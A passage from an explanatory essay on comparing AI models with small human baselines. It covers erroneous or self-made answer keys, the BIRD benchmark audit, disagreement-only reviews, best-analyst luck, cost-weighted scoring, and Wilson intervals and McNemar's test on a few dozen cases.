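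The spread alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. If two of five judges say "yes" to Tarn and Orrin, and the same number say "yes" to Calloway, both pairs get a score of 0.4. That score fairly describes how people understand the question about Calloway, but for Tarn and Orrin it reflects a common mistake, and a model that correctly answers "yes" would lose credit.

Small panels also give a poor estimate of how divided people are. If people in general are evenly divided on a case, a panel of five will still be unanimous one time in 16 and split four to one five times in 16. A key based on shares needs many more judges than a key based on votes, probably dozens per case.

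Ke and colleagues count a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five people gave it, which avoids relying on exact shares. This rule works fairly well when there are many options, but on a yes-or-no question, a three-to-two split makes both answers correct. The rule is also easier for people to meet than for models, because a person's answer counts if just one of the other four agrees.

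A small study should keep the judges' votes but not treat them as the answer. If the judges' reasons show that some overlooked something, the pair is hard, and the key should have one answer regardless of the vote. If each side can still defend its answer, the firm should choose a definition before the test. If the firm doesn't know which definition to choose, the key can list both answers with their conditions. For Calloway, the key would accept "no" from someone who specifies the legal entity and "yes" from someone who specifies the group.

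## When the answer key is wrong or made by those being scored

Even careful voting and adjudication leave some mistakes in an answer key. The simplest assumption is that these mistakes fall at random. Let *q* be the chance that the key is right on a case, and let *a* be the chance that a party, meaning a person or the model, is right. On a yes-or-no question, the party gets a mark in two situations. Either the party and the key are both right, which has probability *aq*, or they are both wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). Two wrong answers always match because only one wrong answer exists. The measured score is therefore:

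*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose the answer key is right 85% of the time. A person or model that is truly right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. One that is truly right 70% of the time scores 64%.

| Key right | Perfect party's score | 90% party's score | 70% party's score | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
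| 85% | 85% | 78% | 64% | 14 points |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The formula can also be written as (1 − *q*) + *a*(2*q* − 1), which shows that key errors multiply any gap between two parties by 2*q* − 1. With *q* at 0.85, the measured gap is 70% of its true size. Random key errors shrink the better party's lead, but on average they don't change who is ahead.

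A researcher who knows *q* can estimate true accuracy from the measured scores. In the supplier study, the model scored 80% and the analysts averaged 65%. If the key is right on 85% of the pairs, their true accuracies are about 93% and 71%, and the gap is about 21 points instead of 15.

When a question has many possible answers, as a calculation does, two wrong answers rarely match, and the score is close to *aq*. In either case, nobody should score much above *q* except by luck. A party that scores 95% against a key that is right 85% of the time is probably making some of the same mistakes as the key.

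### Mistakes that a party shares with the key

Suppose the people who made the key for the 40 supplier pairs overlooked the registration numbers on six pairs like Tarn Valves and Orrin Flow Systems. The model reads the numbers and gets all six pairs right, but one analyst overlooks the numbers, as the makers of the key did.

| | 34 pairs with a right key | 6 pairs with a wrong key | Truly right | Score |
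|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Right on 28 | Right on 6, marked wrong | 34 (85%) | 28 (70%) |
| Analyst | Right on 28 | Wrong on 6, marked right | 28 (70%) | 34 (85%) |

The model is 15 points better than the analyst but appears 15 points worse. If the six errors in the key had been unrelated to anyone's mistakes, the formula would give expected scores of about 30 for the model and 26 for the analyst, which is the right order. The ranking reversed because the analyst and the key were wrong on the same pairs.

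Mistakes shared by the answer key and the test-takers are a particular danger for small human baselines, because the people who make the key often resemble the people who take the test. They may have the same training and habits, and read the same instructions. A model can also share the key's mistakes, especially if another model helped write the key.

### Scoring people against their own votes

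The overlap is greatest when the people being scored also make the answer key. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, and the majority answer becomes the key. Each person matches the key unless both of the others disagree with them, which happens a quarter of the time, so each scores 75% on average. A model that also tosses a coin scores 50% on average, so the people lead by 25 points even though they are guessing too.

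The advantage is smaller for people who know something, but it doesn't disappear. The table assumes that everyone makes mistakes independently.

| People whose majority is the key | Coin-tossers: panel member | Coin-tossers: outside model | Everyone truly right 70% of the time: panel member | Everyone truly right 70% of the time: outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 79% | 61% |
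| 5 | 69% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 15 | 60% | 50% | 71% | 68% |

With a panel of three, a model that is truly right 90% of the time scores only 73%, while people who are truly right 70% of the time score 79%.

A leave-one-out key removes each person's own vote. With five analysts, the researcher scores each one against the majority of the other four. The model must be scored against the same five keys and its scores averaged. Scoring it against the majority of all five would give it a more accurate key than the people had. Under leave-one-out scoring, people who answer by coin toss average 50%, whether or not they belong to the panel.

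Each leave-one-out key rests on fewer votes, so it is wrong more often. The four remaining analysts can also split two to two, which would happen on about 11 of the 40 pairs if each analyst were right 70% of the time. The researcher can give everyone half a mark for a tie, or hire a sixth analyst to make 40 more judgements so that five votes always remain. Leave-one-out keys also don't correct mistakes that the analysts share.

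A separate panel, like the supplier study's three judges, is better if the researcher can collect the extra 120 judgements. The judges should preferably be specialists. If they are accounts assistants from the same agency as the analysts, no one votes on their own answers, but the judges and analysts may still make the same mistakes.

The same rule applies to models. In the accounting-standards dataset described earlier, 11,161 labels are answers on which three language models agreed, so each of those models would score about 100% on those cases.

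### The audit of BIRD

BIRD, a widely used test on structured data, shows how many errors can survive a careful procedure. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* It has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. A system answers each question by writing an SQL query, and gets a mark if the query returns the same result as the one in the answer key.

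Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question. If the queries returned the same result, experts chose the better one for the answer key. If not, the experts worked through the question with the annotators until everyone agreed. Li and colleagues reasoned that two skilled annotators would rarely get the same wrong result from a large database.

According to BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the team rechecked every question in the development set in 2023 and fixed all the errors it found, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. In 2024, the team released Mini-Dev, a selection of 500 "high-quality examples".

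Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of Mini-Dev's 498 distinct examples, or 52.8%. They used OpenAI's o3 model to build an AI agent that ran its own queries on each database and reported any problems. The agent flagged 274 examples, and people confirmed errors in 228 of them. The other 35 faulty examples came from an earlier human audit and from a search for similar mistakes in the same databases. The true number may be higher, since people did not check every example the agent passed.

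| What the question asks about | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Pupils in grades 1 to 12 | The key uses a total that includes kindergarten. |
| Drivers who finished a Formula 1 race | The key omits drivers who finished a lap or more behind the leader. |
| A patient's age | The key subtracts the year of birth from the current year and ignores birthdays. |
| The "doctor's diagnosis" | Two tables have a diagnosis column, and the question doesn't indicate which one to use. |

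The first three are plain mistakes, and two annotators could easily both make them. Some of the material they worked from was also wrong. The notes for a database of Californian schools described one column as not useful, although it distinguishes schools from school districts. Two people who trusted that note would both count districts as schools, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look correct.

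The 52.8% includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers in the key. Ambiguity like that in the diagnosis question was at least part of the problem in 78 of the 263 examples. A random sample of 100 questions from the full development set better indicates how often the key is wrong. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of those questions and changed the key's query in 41.

They then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh. On average, systems moved five places.

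After the corrections, 26 of CHESS's answers went from wrong to right. On 12 of those questions, the researchers had corrected only the key's query, and 11 of CHESS's original queries agreed with the new key, so CHESS had evidently been right on those 11. On the other 14, the researchers had also changed the question or the background information supplied with it, so some of the improvement came from a clearer test.

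Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had counted repeated entries more than once, as the annotators had, and it lost those marks when the researchers corrected the key. CHESS had counted correctly on both questions but had received no credit under the original key. This is a smaller example of the Tarn and Orrin problem in a real test.

A sample of 100 questions is too small to settle the order of 16 systems, several of which have similar scores. The new key may also favour systems that interpret questions as o3 does, because the researchers revised each question up to three times to reach agreement with their o3-based agent. But such a bias would not explain mistakes such as counting kindergarten as one of grades 1 to 12.

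### Where BIRD's human score came from

BIRD's website attributes its human baseline of 92.96% to data engineers and database students. Each had to answer at least nine out of ten questions correctly to be hired, and they had practised on most of the dataset while experts corrected their work.

The team divided the questions into ten batches and kept the last two for testing. The human score came from the annotators' first unaided attempts at those questions. The annotators and experts then corrected the same attempts, and the corrected queries became the answer key.

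The 92.96% therefore measures roughly how often a first answer needed no correction. If nobody noticed an annotator's mistake, it went into the key and counted as a correct human answer, and a model that avoided it lost a mark. The people also had the background information that BIRD supplies with its questions, such as the meaning of a code. Without it, they scored 72.37%.

The test questions are hidden, so Jin and colleagues could not audit them. If the test key is wrong 41% of the time, the rate at which the researchers changed queries in the development sample, then at most 66% of the people's first answers could have been right. Those answers differed from the key on only about 7% of the questions, so at least 34% must have matched a wrong key. The test key may be better than the development sample, since the annotators had more practice by then. Some wrong queries also return the right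 result, and some of the 41 changes went with changes to the question. Still, a score of 93% is weak evidence of accuracy when the people being scored helped make the key.

Researchers still use the number as the mark to beat. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a model trained for this task reached 92.97% and exceeded the human benchmark for the first time. But the model answered the corrected Mini-Dev questions, while the people answered the 1,789 hidden test questions and were scored against the original key. Because the tests differ, the 0.01-point gap doesn't show whether the model is better than the annotators. It may well be, possibly by a wide margin, but finding out would require testing people on the corrected questions. Even 100 of them would be much more informative than the old score.

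### Reviewing only the disagreements

Checking every answer in a key takes a lot of work, so researchers often check only those where the model's answer differs from the key. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) did this with records of office tasks. For each task, a language model had decided which of 15 permissions an AI agent would need, such as permission to read email or query a database. One reviewer labelled 60 records without seeing the model's choices, making 688 yes-or-no decisions.

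The reviewer then went back to the disagreements, this time with the model's justification for each, and judged 10 to be human errors, 8 model errors and 2 ambiguous. The paper describes these as 20 disputed records, but its percentages fit 20 single decisions on 19 records.

The review was worth doing because, without it, the model would have lost marks for ten of the reviewer's mistakes. However, the reviewer was judging their own earlier answers, which Noyan acknowledges as a source of bias. They might have defended those answers out of pride or abandoned them too readily when the model gave a persuasive reason.

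Nobody rechecked the other 668 decisions. When only one model is involved, this kind of review can raise its score but never lower it. The review can change the mark on a disputed answer from wrong to right, but an answer that matched the key stays marked right even if both were wrong.

How much this matters depends on how many mistakes the model and the key share. Suppose a model and a panel of judges are each right on 80 of 100 supplier pairs, and a perfect referee settles all their disagreements.

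| How the mistakes fall | Both wrong | Disagreements | Model's score before review | Model's score after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 32 | 68% | 84% |
| 15 pairs mislead both, and each misses 5 others | 15 | 10 | 90% | 95% |

The model's true score is 80% in both rows. The review moves the measured score closer to 80% in the first row but further from it in the second, even though the referee never makes a mistake. Few disagreements can therefore mean either that the key is good or that the model and the judges make the same mistakes.

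Using an AI reviewer to choose what people check creates a similar problem. Thinking Machines reports that when researchers audited about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, most of the errors an o3-based reviewer flagged were real, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged. People who checked only the questions it flagged would have missed most of the errors.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. If a tenth of them were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one error 96% of the time.

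### When the adjudicators can see the model's reasons

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, also reviewed only disagreements, but they let models influence the rulings more directly. Each case was a news article with a machine-written summary, and the task was to decide whether the summary contained a hallucination, meaning something the article didn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave a verdict and a reason, and quoted the phrase at fault if they reported a hallucination.

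If the two models and the existing label all agreed, the label stayed. Otherwise, two of the paper's authors judged the case separately while looking at the old label and both models' output. They did this for all 41 disputed cases in the QAGS-C collection and the first 100 of 242 in the SummEval collection.

| QAGS-C, 235 summaries | Matches with old labels | Matches with new labels |
|---|---|---|
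| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 206 (87.7%) | 226 (96.2%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 202 (86.0%) | 212 (90.2%) |

Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the models detected subtle errors that the original annotators missed. That is plausible, since one unsupported detail in a summary is easy to overlook. When both models' labels differed from the original, the adjudicators agreed with the models' labels in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval.

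But the adjudicators saw arguments from the models and none for the old labels. Claims of hallucination also identified a phrase to check, and the adjudicators judged that 34 of the 41 QAGS-C cases contained a hallucination. They may have been recognising real errors or accepting weak objections that they would never have raised themselves. They also used their own definitions of hallucination, which may have differed from those of the original annotators.

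If the two adjudicators still disagreed after talking, the majority among their two answers, the two models' answers and the old label decided the case. When both models gave the same answer, only one adjudicator had to agree with it for it to have a majority. The paper doesn't report how many cases were decided this way, so the rule may have affected very few.

To show how much the models' reasons mattered, the adjudicators could judge each case without the models' output, record their answer, then read the output and answer again. The new answer would probably be better if they changed their minds because a model had pointed to a detail in the article. But when a case depends on how hallucination is defined, a changed answer would mean that the model's output had in effect set the definition used to score it. For the supplier pairs, a specialist who reads the model's "no" on Calloway "because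 the registration numbers differ" may stop considering the whole group.

### Answers known in advance

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making cases whose answers they already know. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice faulty data in tables. For each clean table, experts wrote a question and a program that calculates the answer, then wrote other programs that plant errors in the tables.

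One example is a table of taxi rides with the question "What is the average fare per mile?" A program might change one fare to −1, delete a distance or make a ride end before it starts. It also produces a repaired table, with the damaged value restored or the row removed. The answer key is calculated from the repaired table. The planted error always affects the answer, so someone who ignores it gets a wrong answer or none at all.

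Nobody votes on the answers, so people can't score themselves against their own opinions. Researchers who invent a whole dataset with a known effect have the same advantage. Once the programs exist, the method also produces many cases with little extra work. Gu and colleagues turned 53 questions into 2,980 by varying the errors and the size of the tables. In their tests with code execution, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, correctly answered every question about clean tables but only 41% of those about tables with a logical contradiction.

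The experts still had to write 260 programs to plant the errors and check one another's work. A mistake in one program could put the same wrong answer into the key for dozens of tables. They also had to decide what counts as a proper repair. If a fare is missing, one analyst might drop the ride while another estimates the fare from the distance. RADAR leaves out cases with several plausible corrections, which are the ambiguous cases that many studies of real data want to include. It also plants only one of five types of error at a time, while a real ledger may have many types at once, including some nobody has thought of.

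For the supplier study, the researcher could copy a record from a clean register, then misspell the name, change the address or remove the word "Ltd". The researcher would then know for certain that both records name the same company. But if the researcher also deletes the registration number and changes the name completely, nobody could tell from the two records that they are duplicates. "Cannot tell" would then be the best answer, but it would be scored as wrong.

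Planted pairs may be most useful as a check on the human key. The researcher could mix 20 of them with the 40 real pairs and give all 60 to the judges, the analysts and the model. If the judges' majority is right on 17 of the 20, *q* is about 0.85. This is only a rough estimate, because 20 pairs is a small sample and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the judges and most of the analysts miss the same planted pairs while the model gets them right, the key probably favours the analysts on the real pairs too.

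## What to score: the average analyst, the vote, the best, and the size of errors

In the 40-pair example, the model leads the mean analyst by 15 points, the best analyst by 5 and the analysts' majority vote by 2.5. A report could call any of these three baselines "human performance".

The mean score is the right figure if the firm would give each pair to one accounts assistant, whoever was free. The vote's score is the right one if several assistants would check every pair. The best score matters if the firm could give all the work to its best assistant, which requires knowing who that is.

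The model also has more than one score, because it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gets 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 pairs right in five runs, a mean of 32. The majority answer of the five runs is right on 33. Voting raises the model's score by one pair and the analysts' by five (from 26 to 31), because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

| What the firm wants to know | Human figure | Model figure | Gap |
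|---|---|---|---|
| Is one run better than one assistant? | Mean analyst, 65% | Mean of the runs, 80% | 15 points |
| Is one run better than five assistants who vote? | Vote, 77.5% | Mean of the runs, 80% | 2.5 points |
| Are five runs better than five assistants? | Vote, 77.5% | Vote of the runs, 82.5% | 5 points |
| Is one run better than the ablest assistant? | Best analyst, 75% | Mean of the runs, 80% | 5 points |

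A single run's score is a fair estimate of the mean across runs, but it could be 75% or 85% by luck. Comparing the best run (85%) with the mean analyst would show a 20-point lead. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 critique of "superhuman" claims, recommends publishing each person's answers so that readers can work out the best score, the worst and the gap between them. Publishing each run's answers would allow the same calculations, and would also show whether two runs that each get 32 pairs right are right on the same pairs. A firm would want to know if the model's answers changed between "yes" and "no" on a quarter of its ledger.

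*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart one person and a group can be. It tests whether models can use ingredient lists, nutrition tables and photographs to predict which of two plant-based foods tasters will find more like the animal product it imitates. The answer key was the average rating of a large panel. The median taster agreed with the key on 65.0% of pairs and the best model on 66.1%. By comparing two halves of the panel, Thomas and colleagues estimated that the panel's own rankings are reliable only up to 82.5%. The best model is therefore about as good as a typical taster but well short of a panel. The second comparison should matter most to a food company that now pays for panels.

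### The luck in "the best analyst"

Suppose the five analysts are equally able, and each has a 65% chance of being right on any pair. On 40 pairs, each will get 26 right on average, but luck will spread their scores with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 3 pairs. The highest of the five scores will average about 29.5 pairs, or 74%, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

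So the "best analyst" would appear to be nine points better than the others despite being no more skilled. In nearly half of such studies, someone would score 30 or more. The invented scores of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 have a standard deviation of 3.2, almost exactly what luck alone would produce, so we have no reason to think that the analyst who scored 30 is the most skilled.

Luck raises the top score more when there are more analysts. The top score among 20 equally able analysts would average 79%, practically level with the model. Adding cases reduces this effect, so with 400 pairs the top score among five analysts would average 68%. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect of luck if some pairs are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone, because scores then vary less.

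Testing the top scorer again on 40 fresh pairs removes the upward bias, because the luck that helped them win the first test doesn't carry over. The second score will average 65% if all five are equally able, or 75% if the top scorer really is right 75% of the time. A single retest may still come out several points too high or too low, since it covers only 40 pairs. Recalculating accuracy for the top ten students on the same questions, as in the table-combining study, doesn't remove the bias.

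The model's score is also partly due to luck if a researcher tries ten prompts on the 40 pairs and reports the best one. The researcher should choose the prompt using practice pairs instead.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) uses the best-performer standard. Each person or model had 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor to solve an AI research problem, and the same AI coder ran the experiments they designed. The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so the baseline on each task is the best of about three attempts, and the overall baseline probably combines several people's results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as this baseline.

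That figure measures speed. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model gets a 2. On the quality of the final result, with a deliberately naive solution at 0 and the best expert at 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. It would therefore be wrong to read the speed figure as "2.3 times as good as the best expert".

The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. Beating that attempt is better evidence than beating the average expert would be, but the uncertainty is still large. The published range for the 2.3 is 1.15 to 4.37, which allows for different tasks and different model runs but treats the best human attempts as fixed. Three other experts per task might have set a higher or lower mark. Nobody retested the winners, which would have cost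 about $9,000 an attempt. The researchers did separate choosing from measuring when they looked at the best of several model runs. They picked the run with the best score on one set of data and reported its score on another.

### Twenty scripts from one model

Scoring by the share of correct answers treats all mistakes as equal. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured how large a model's mistakes were and how much they varied from run to run. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics contest and compared its work with the original entries.

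*Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which entrants wrote a single script to estimate the effect of a "treatment" in any dataset it received. The organisers had in mind a study of how birth weight affects a child's IQ. They took 58 real background variables for 4,802 children, then simulated which children were treated and their outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Treated and untreated children differed in other ways, so simply comparing their average outcomes would give the wrong answer. The organisers repeated the simulation 100 times in each of 77 settings, producing 7,700 datasets.

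The main score is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth across datasets. Differences are measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Four errors of 0.1 give a score of 0.1, while three perfect estimates and one error of 2 give a score of 1, so a single large error can dominate the score. Most methods in the contest scored about 0.05 or less, and the typical true effect was 0.68.

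Perrett and colleagues had Codex write 20 scripts independently, all from the same prompt.

| What happened | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Comparable to middling contest entries | 8 |
| Ran without extreme errors, but did worse | 4 |
| Error between 3 and 2,600 standard deviations | 3 |
| Error above 100 billion standard deviations | 2 |
| Failed to run | 3 |

The eight respectable scripts all used the same ready-made package, which fits a "causal forest", a large collection of decision trees that estimate the treatment's effect. Even their uncertainty ranges missed the true effect more often than those of most human entries. Eleven of the other twelve scripts used hand-written code for a weighting method, which counts some untreated children more heavily so that the untreated group resembles the treated one. The formula was wrong in several of these scripts.

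The code suggests how an error can reach 100 billion. The weights depend on the fraction *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a child's estimated chance of treatment. This fraction is 99 when *p* is 0.99, but about a million when *p* is 0.999999. Some of the scripts capped *p* at 0.99. The two with the largest errors did not, so one child with a *p* very close to 1 could outweigh all the others combined.

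Scoring only the share of correct scripts would have hidden nearly all of this. If "correct" meant that the script ran, Codex would score 85%. If it meant matching a middling entry, Codex would score 40%. Under that second definition, a script off by 3 standard deviations would get the same zero as one off by 200 billion or one that crashed.

The largest errors aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Anyone would notice an effect of 100 billion standard deviations, and a script that crashes gives no answer to act on, but an estimate that is wrong by 0.5 could easily reach a published report. A single disastrous dataset among 7,700 can also push the root mean squared error into the billions, so it would help to know how many datasets each script got badly wrong.

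The variation between runs matters most to someone who would use the first script Codex wrote, since they had a 40% chance of getting a decent one. Someone willing to run all 20 scripts could take the median estimate for each dataset, which is the numerical equivalent of a vote. Only five of the 17 working scripts had extreme errors, so the median would always fall within the range of the other twelve. Perrett and colleagues don't report results for the median, which might have made Codex look much steadier.

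### Was it a fair comparison?

The entrants chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of statisticians. The organisers announced the contest to a mailing list of about 800 people and elsewhere online. They ended up with 15 automated methods, including a simple linear model they added themselves. People who enter a contest tend to have a method they know well, and they can stay out if it isn't working. They also submitted finished work, whereas Codex's scripts look like first drafts.

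Perrett and colleagues also count only nine of the 15 as the work of human experts. They call the other six, which used naive or older methods, "historical strawmen". Excluding those six makes the experts look better and more alike, but even the six had errors far smaller than Codex's worst.

Another nine methods in the human group date from after the contest. The organisers made most of them by modifying and combining the leading entries once they knew the results, then scored them on the same 7,700 datasets. Two of the organisers, Hill and Scott, also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Luck is a small concern with so many datasets, but the nine original expert entries are the cleaner baseline because the later methods had the benefit of hindsight, which Codex lacked.

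A bigger problem is that the paper never mentions letting Codex run or repair its scripts. All three failures had the same cause: the script applied a fitted model to a category that was missing from the data used to fit it. A trial run would probably have revealed this and might also have revealed the enormous errors, although a script that went badly wrong on only a few datasets could have passed. The human entrants couldn't see the contest data either, but they could test their scripts on their own data. Dorie and colleagues report that one human entry often failed to run and needed numerous restarts, but it stayed in the results.

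Perrett and colleagues reply to a related objection, that better prompts might have helped, by arguing that the improvement would reflect the expertise of whoever wrote them. That is a reasonable answer about prompts, but it doesn't apply to letting Codex run its code. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tests an AI agent on 231 of the contest's datasets. It also compares several ways of using a model, including one that provides only instructions and a data sample and another that lets the model write and run code. A similar comparison could distinguish the limits of Codex's ability from the limits of the test setup.

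The model is also old by now, having been released on 18 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). On *TasteVal*, the closely related GPT-5.2 scored 0.28 on the speed measure, while OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 1.60. TasteVal is a different task, but this gap makes Codex's failure rate a poor guide to current models.

The remaining finding is narrower than the paper's title. One model, given one prompt and apparently no chance to check its work, produced scripts of very uneven quality. This is still useful to know, because people do use first drafts, and a single run would have made the model look either competent or hopeless.

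### Costs, "cannot tell" and time

In the supplier ledger, no error can reach 100 billion, but the two kinds of mistake still have different costs. If someone misses a duplicate, the firm may pay an invoice twice. If someone merges two separate companies, it may send one company's money to the other. Suppose the mistakes on the 40 pairs fall like this:

| | Missed duplicates | Wrong merges | Cost at £100 each | Cost if a wrong merge costs £400 |
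|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst (26 right) | 12 | 2 | £1,400 | £2,000 |
| Model (32 right) | 2 | 6 | £800 | £2,600 |

The model is 15 points more accurate in both cases, but in the second its mistakes cost the firm more. The total costs are equal when a wrong merge costs 2.5 times as much as a missed duplicate. The researcher may not know the firm's costs, so the report should give the number of each kind of mistake so that the firm can calculate the total itself.

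"Cannot tell" answers raise a similar problem. The earlier analyst had 26 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 6 of "cannot tell", while the model answered every pair and got 32 right and 8 wrong. The model scores 15 points higher, but both made eight mistakes, and the whole gap comes from the six pairs that the analyst would have passed to someone else. It is clearer to report both the share of pairs answered and the accuracy on those pairs. The analyst answered 85% of the pairs and was right on 76% of those, while the model answered all of them and was right on 80%.

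If the study needs a single score, it can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "cannot tell" and −*c* for a wrong one. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so answering raises their expected score only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 75% with a penalty of 3. The analysts and the model need to know the penalty before they start, or the score will partly measure how well they guessed it.

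The time that people and the model took belongs in the report beside their accuracy, but as a separate figure, because dividing right answers by hours would reward haste. In *TasteVal*, the median expert worked 67 hours on an attempt and the median model run took 48. Costs differed much more, with an average expert attempt costing $9,123 and one by Opus 5.5 costing $282.

The vote is less attractive once time is counted. An assistant who needs 90 seconds per pair can get through the firm's 1,000 flagged pairs in 25 hours, while five who vote need 125 hours between them. If the accuracy on the 40 pairs held for the full list, the vote would get 775 right instead of 650. The firm would be paying for 100 extra hours to get 125 more pairs right, and one run of the model would get about 800 right.

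## Reading an accuracy gap on a few dozen cases

The firm has 1,000 flagged pairs of supplier records, and the researcher tested the model on 40 of them. The model got 32 right, or 80%. On a different 40 it might have got 29 or 35, so the researcher needs a range for its accuracy on all 1,000 pairs. A 95% confidence interval is such a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true figure in 95% of studies.

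The usual method calculates the range for a score *p* on *n* cases as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the model, that gives 68% to 92%. The method works well with thousands of cases but can produce nonsense with a few dozen. If the model got all 40 pairs right, the range would be 100% to 100%, which would imply that it could never make a mistake.

In 1927, Edwin Wilson proposed a better method. It keeps every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from that true accuracy instead of from the score. With *z* = 1.96, the ends of the range are:

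(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the model, the middle of the range is (0.8 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.774, and each end is 0.121 away from it, so the range is about 65% to 90%. It extends further below 80% than above it because 80% is closer to 100% than to 0%.

| Right out of 40 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (the analyst) | 50% to 80% | 50% to 78% |
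| 32 (the model) | 68% to 92% | 65% to 90% |
| 38 | 88% to 102% | 83% to 99% |
| 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual method for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 tests. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how many intervals included them.

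With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval included the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It missed more often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same results thousands of times, also included the true accuracy too rarely, but Wilson's method did well.

The usual interval is least reliable when scores are near 100%, where current models often are. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the usual interval from a 40-case test will include that figure only about 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Wilson's interval.

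Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's method or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones, it gives a 95% probability that the model's accuracy is between 65% and 89%, almost the same range as Wilson's. The simulation suited this method because the researchers drew the true accuracies just as the method assumes. But when they drew mostly high or mostly low accuracies instead, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

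### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

The model's interval (65% to 90%) overlaps the analyst's (50% to 78%). The two could be equally good, but the overlap isn't a sound reason to think so, though many readers would treat it as one.

Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a standard for a real difference. For two equally good test-takers to score far apart, one usually has to be lucky and the other unlucky, which happens less often than either alone. Suppose two models take separate tests of 400 cases and score 80% and 73%. Their 95% confidence intervals are 76% to 84% and 68% to 77%, which overlap slightly. Yet two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 2% of the time.

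The bigger problem is that the intervals ignore which pairs each party got right. The model and the analyst answered the same 40 pairs, and totals of 32 and 26 can arise in very different ways:

| Both right | Only the model right | Only the analyst right | Both wrong | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0.29 |

The intervals are identical in all three rows, but the top row is much stronger evidence that the model is better than the analyst, because there the model got right every pair that the analyst did, plus six more.

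### The 16 pairs that count

The middle row shows the invented study. On 24 of its 40 pairs, the model and the analyst were both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't favour either. Of the other 16, the model got 11 right and the analyst got 5.

If the two were equally good, each of those 16 pairs would be like a coin toss. There are 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, and 6,885 of them (10.5%) have at least 11 heads. A split at least that lopsided in the analyst's favour would have been just as surprising, so the researcher doubles the figure and gets a *p*-value of 0.21. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which is valid with a few dozen cases because it needs no large-sample approximation.

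If the model and the analyst were equally good, 16 pairs would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Researchers conventionally want a *p*-value below 0.05, which would have taken a split of at least 13 to 3. So the study hasn't shown that the model is better than this analyst.

The 40 pairs also don't show that the model and the firm's assistant are equally accurate. The usual interval for the paired gap runs from about −4 to 34 points, so the model could be 4 points worse than the assistant or 34 points better, and that difference would matter a great deal to the firm. Bowyer and colleagues found that non-Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow on small tests, so the interval should probably be a little wider.

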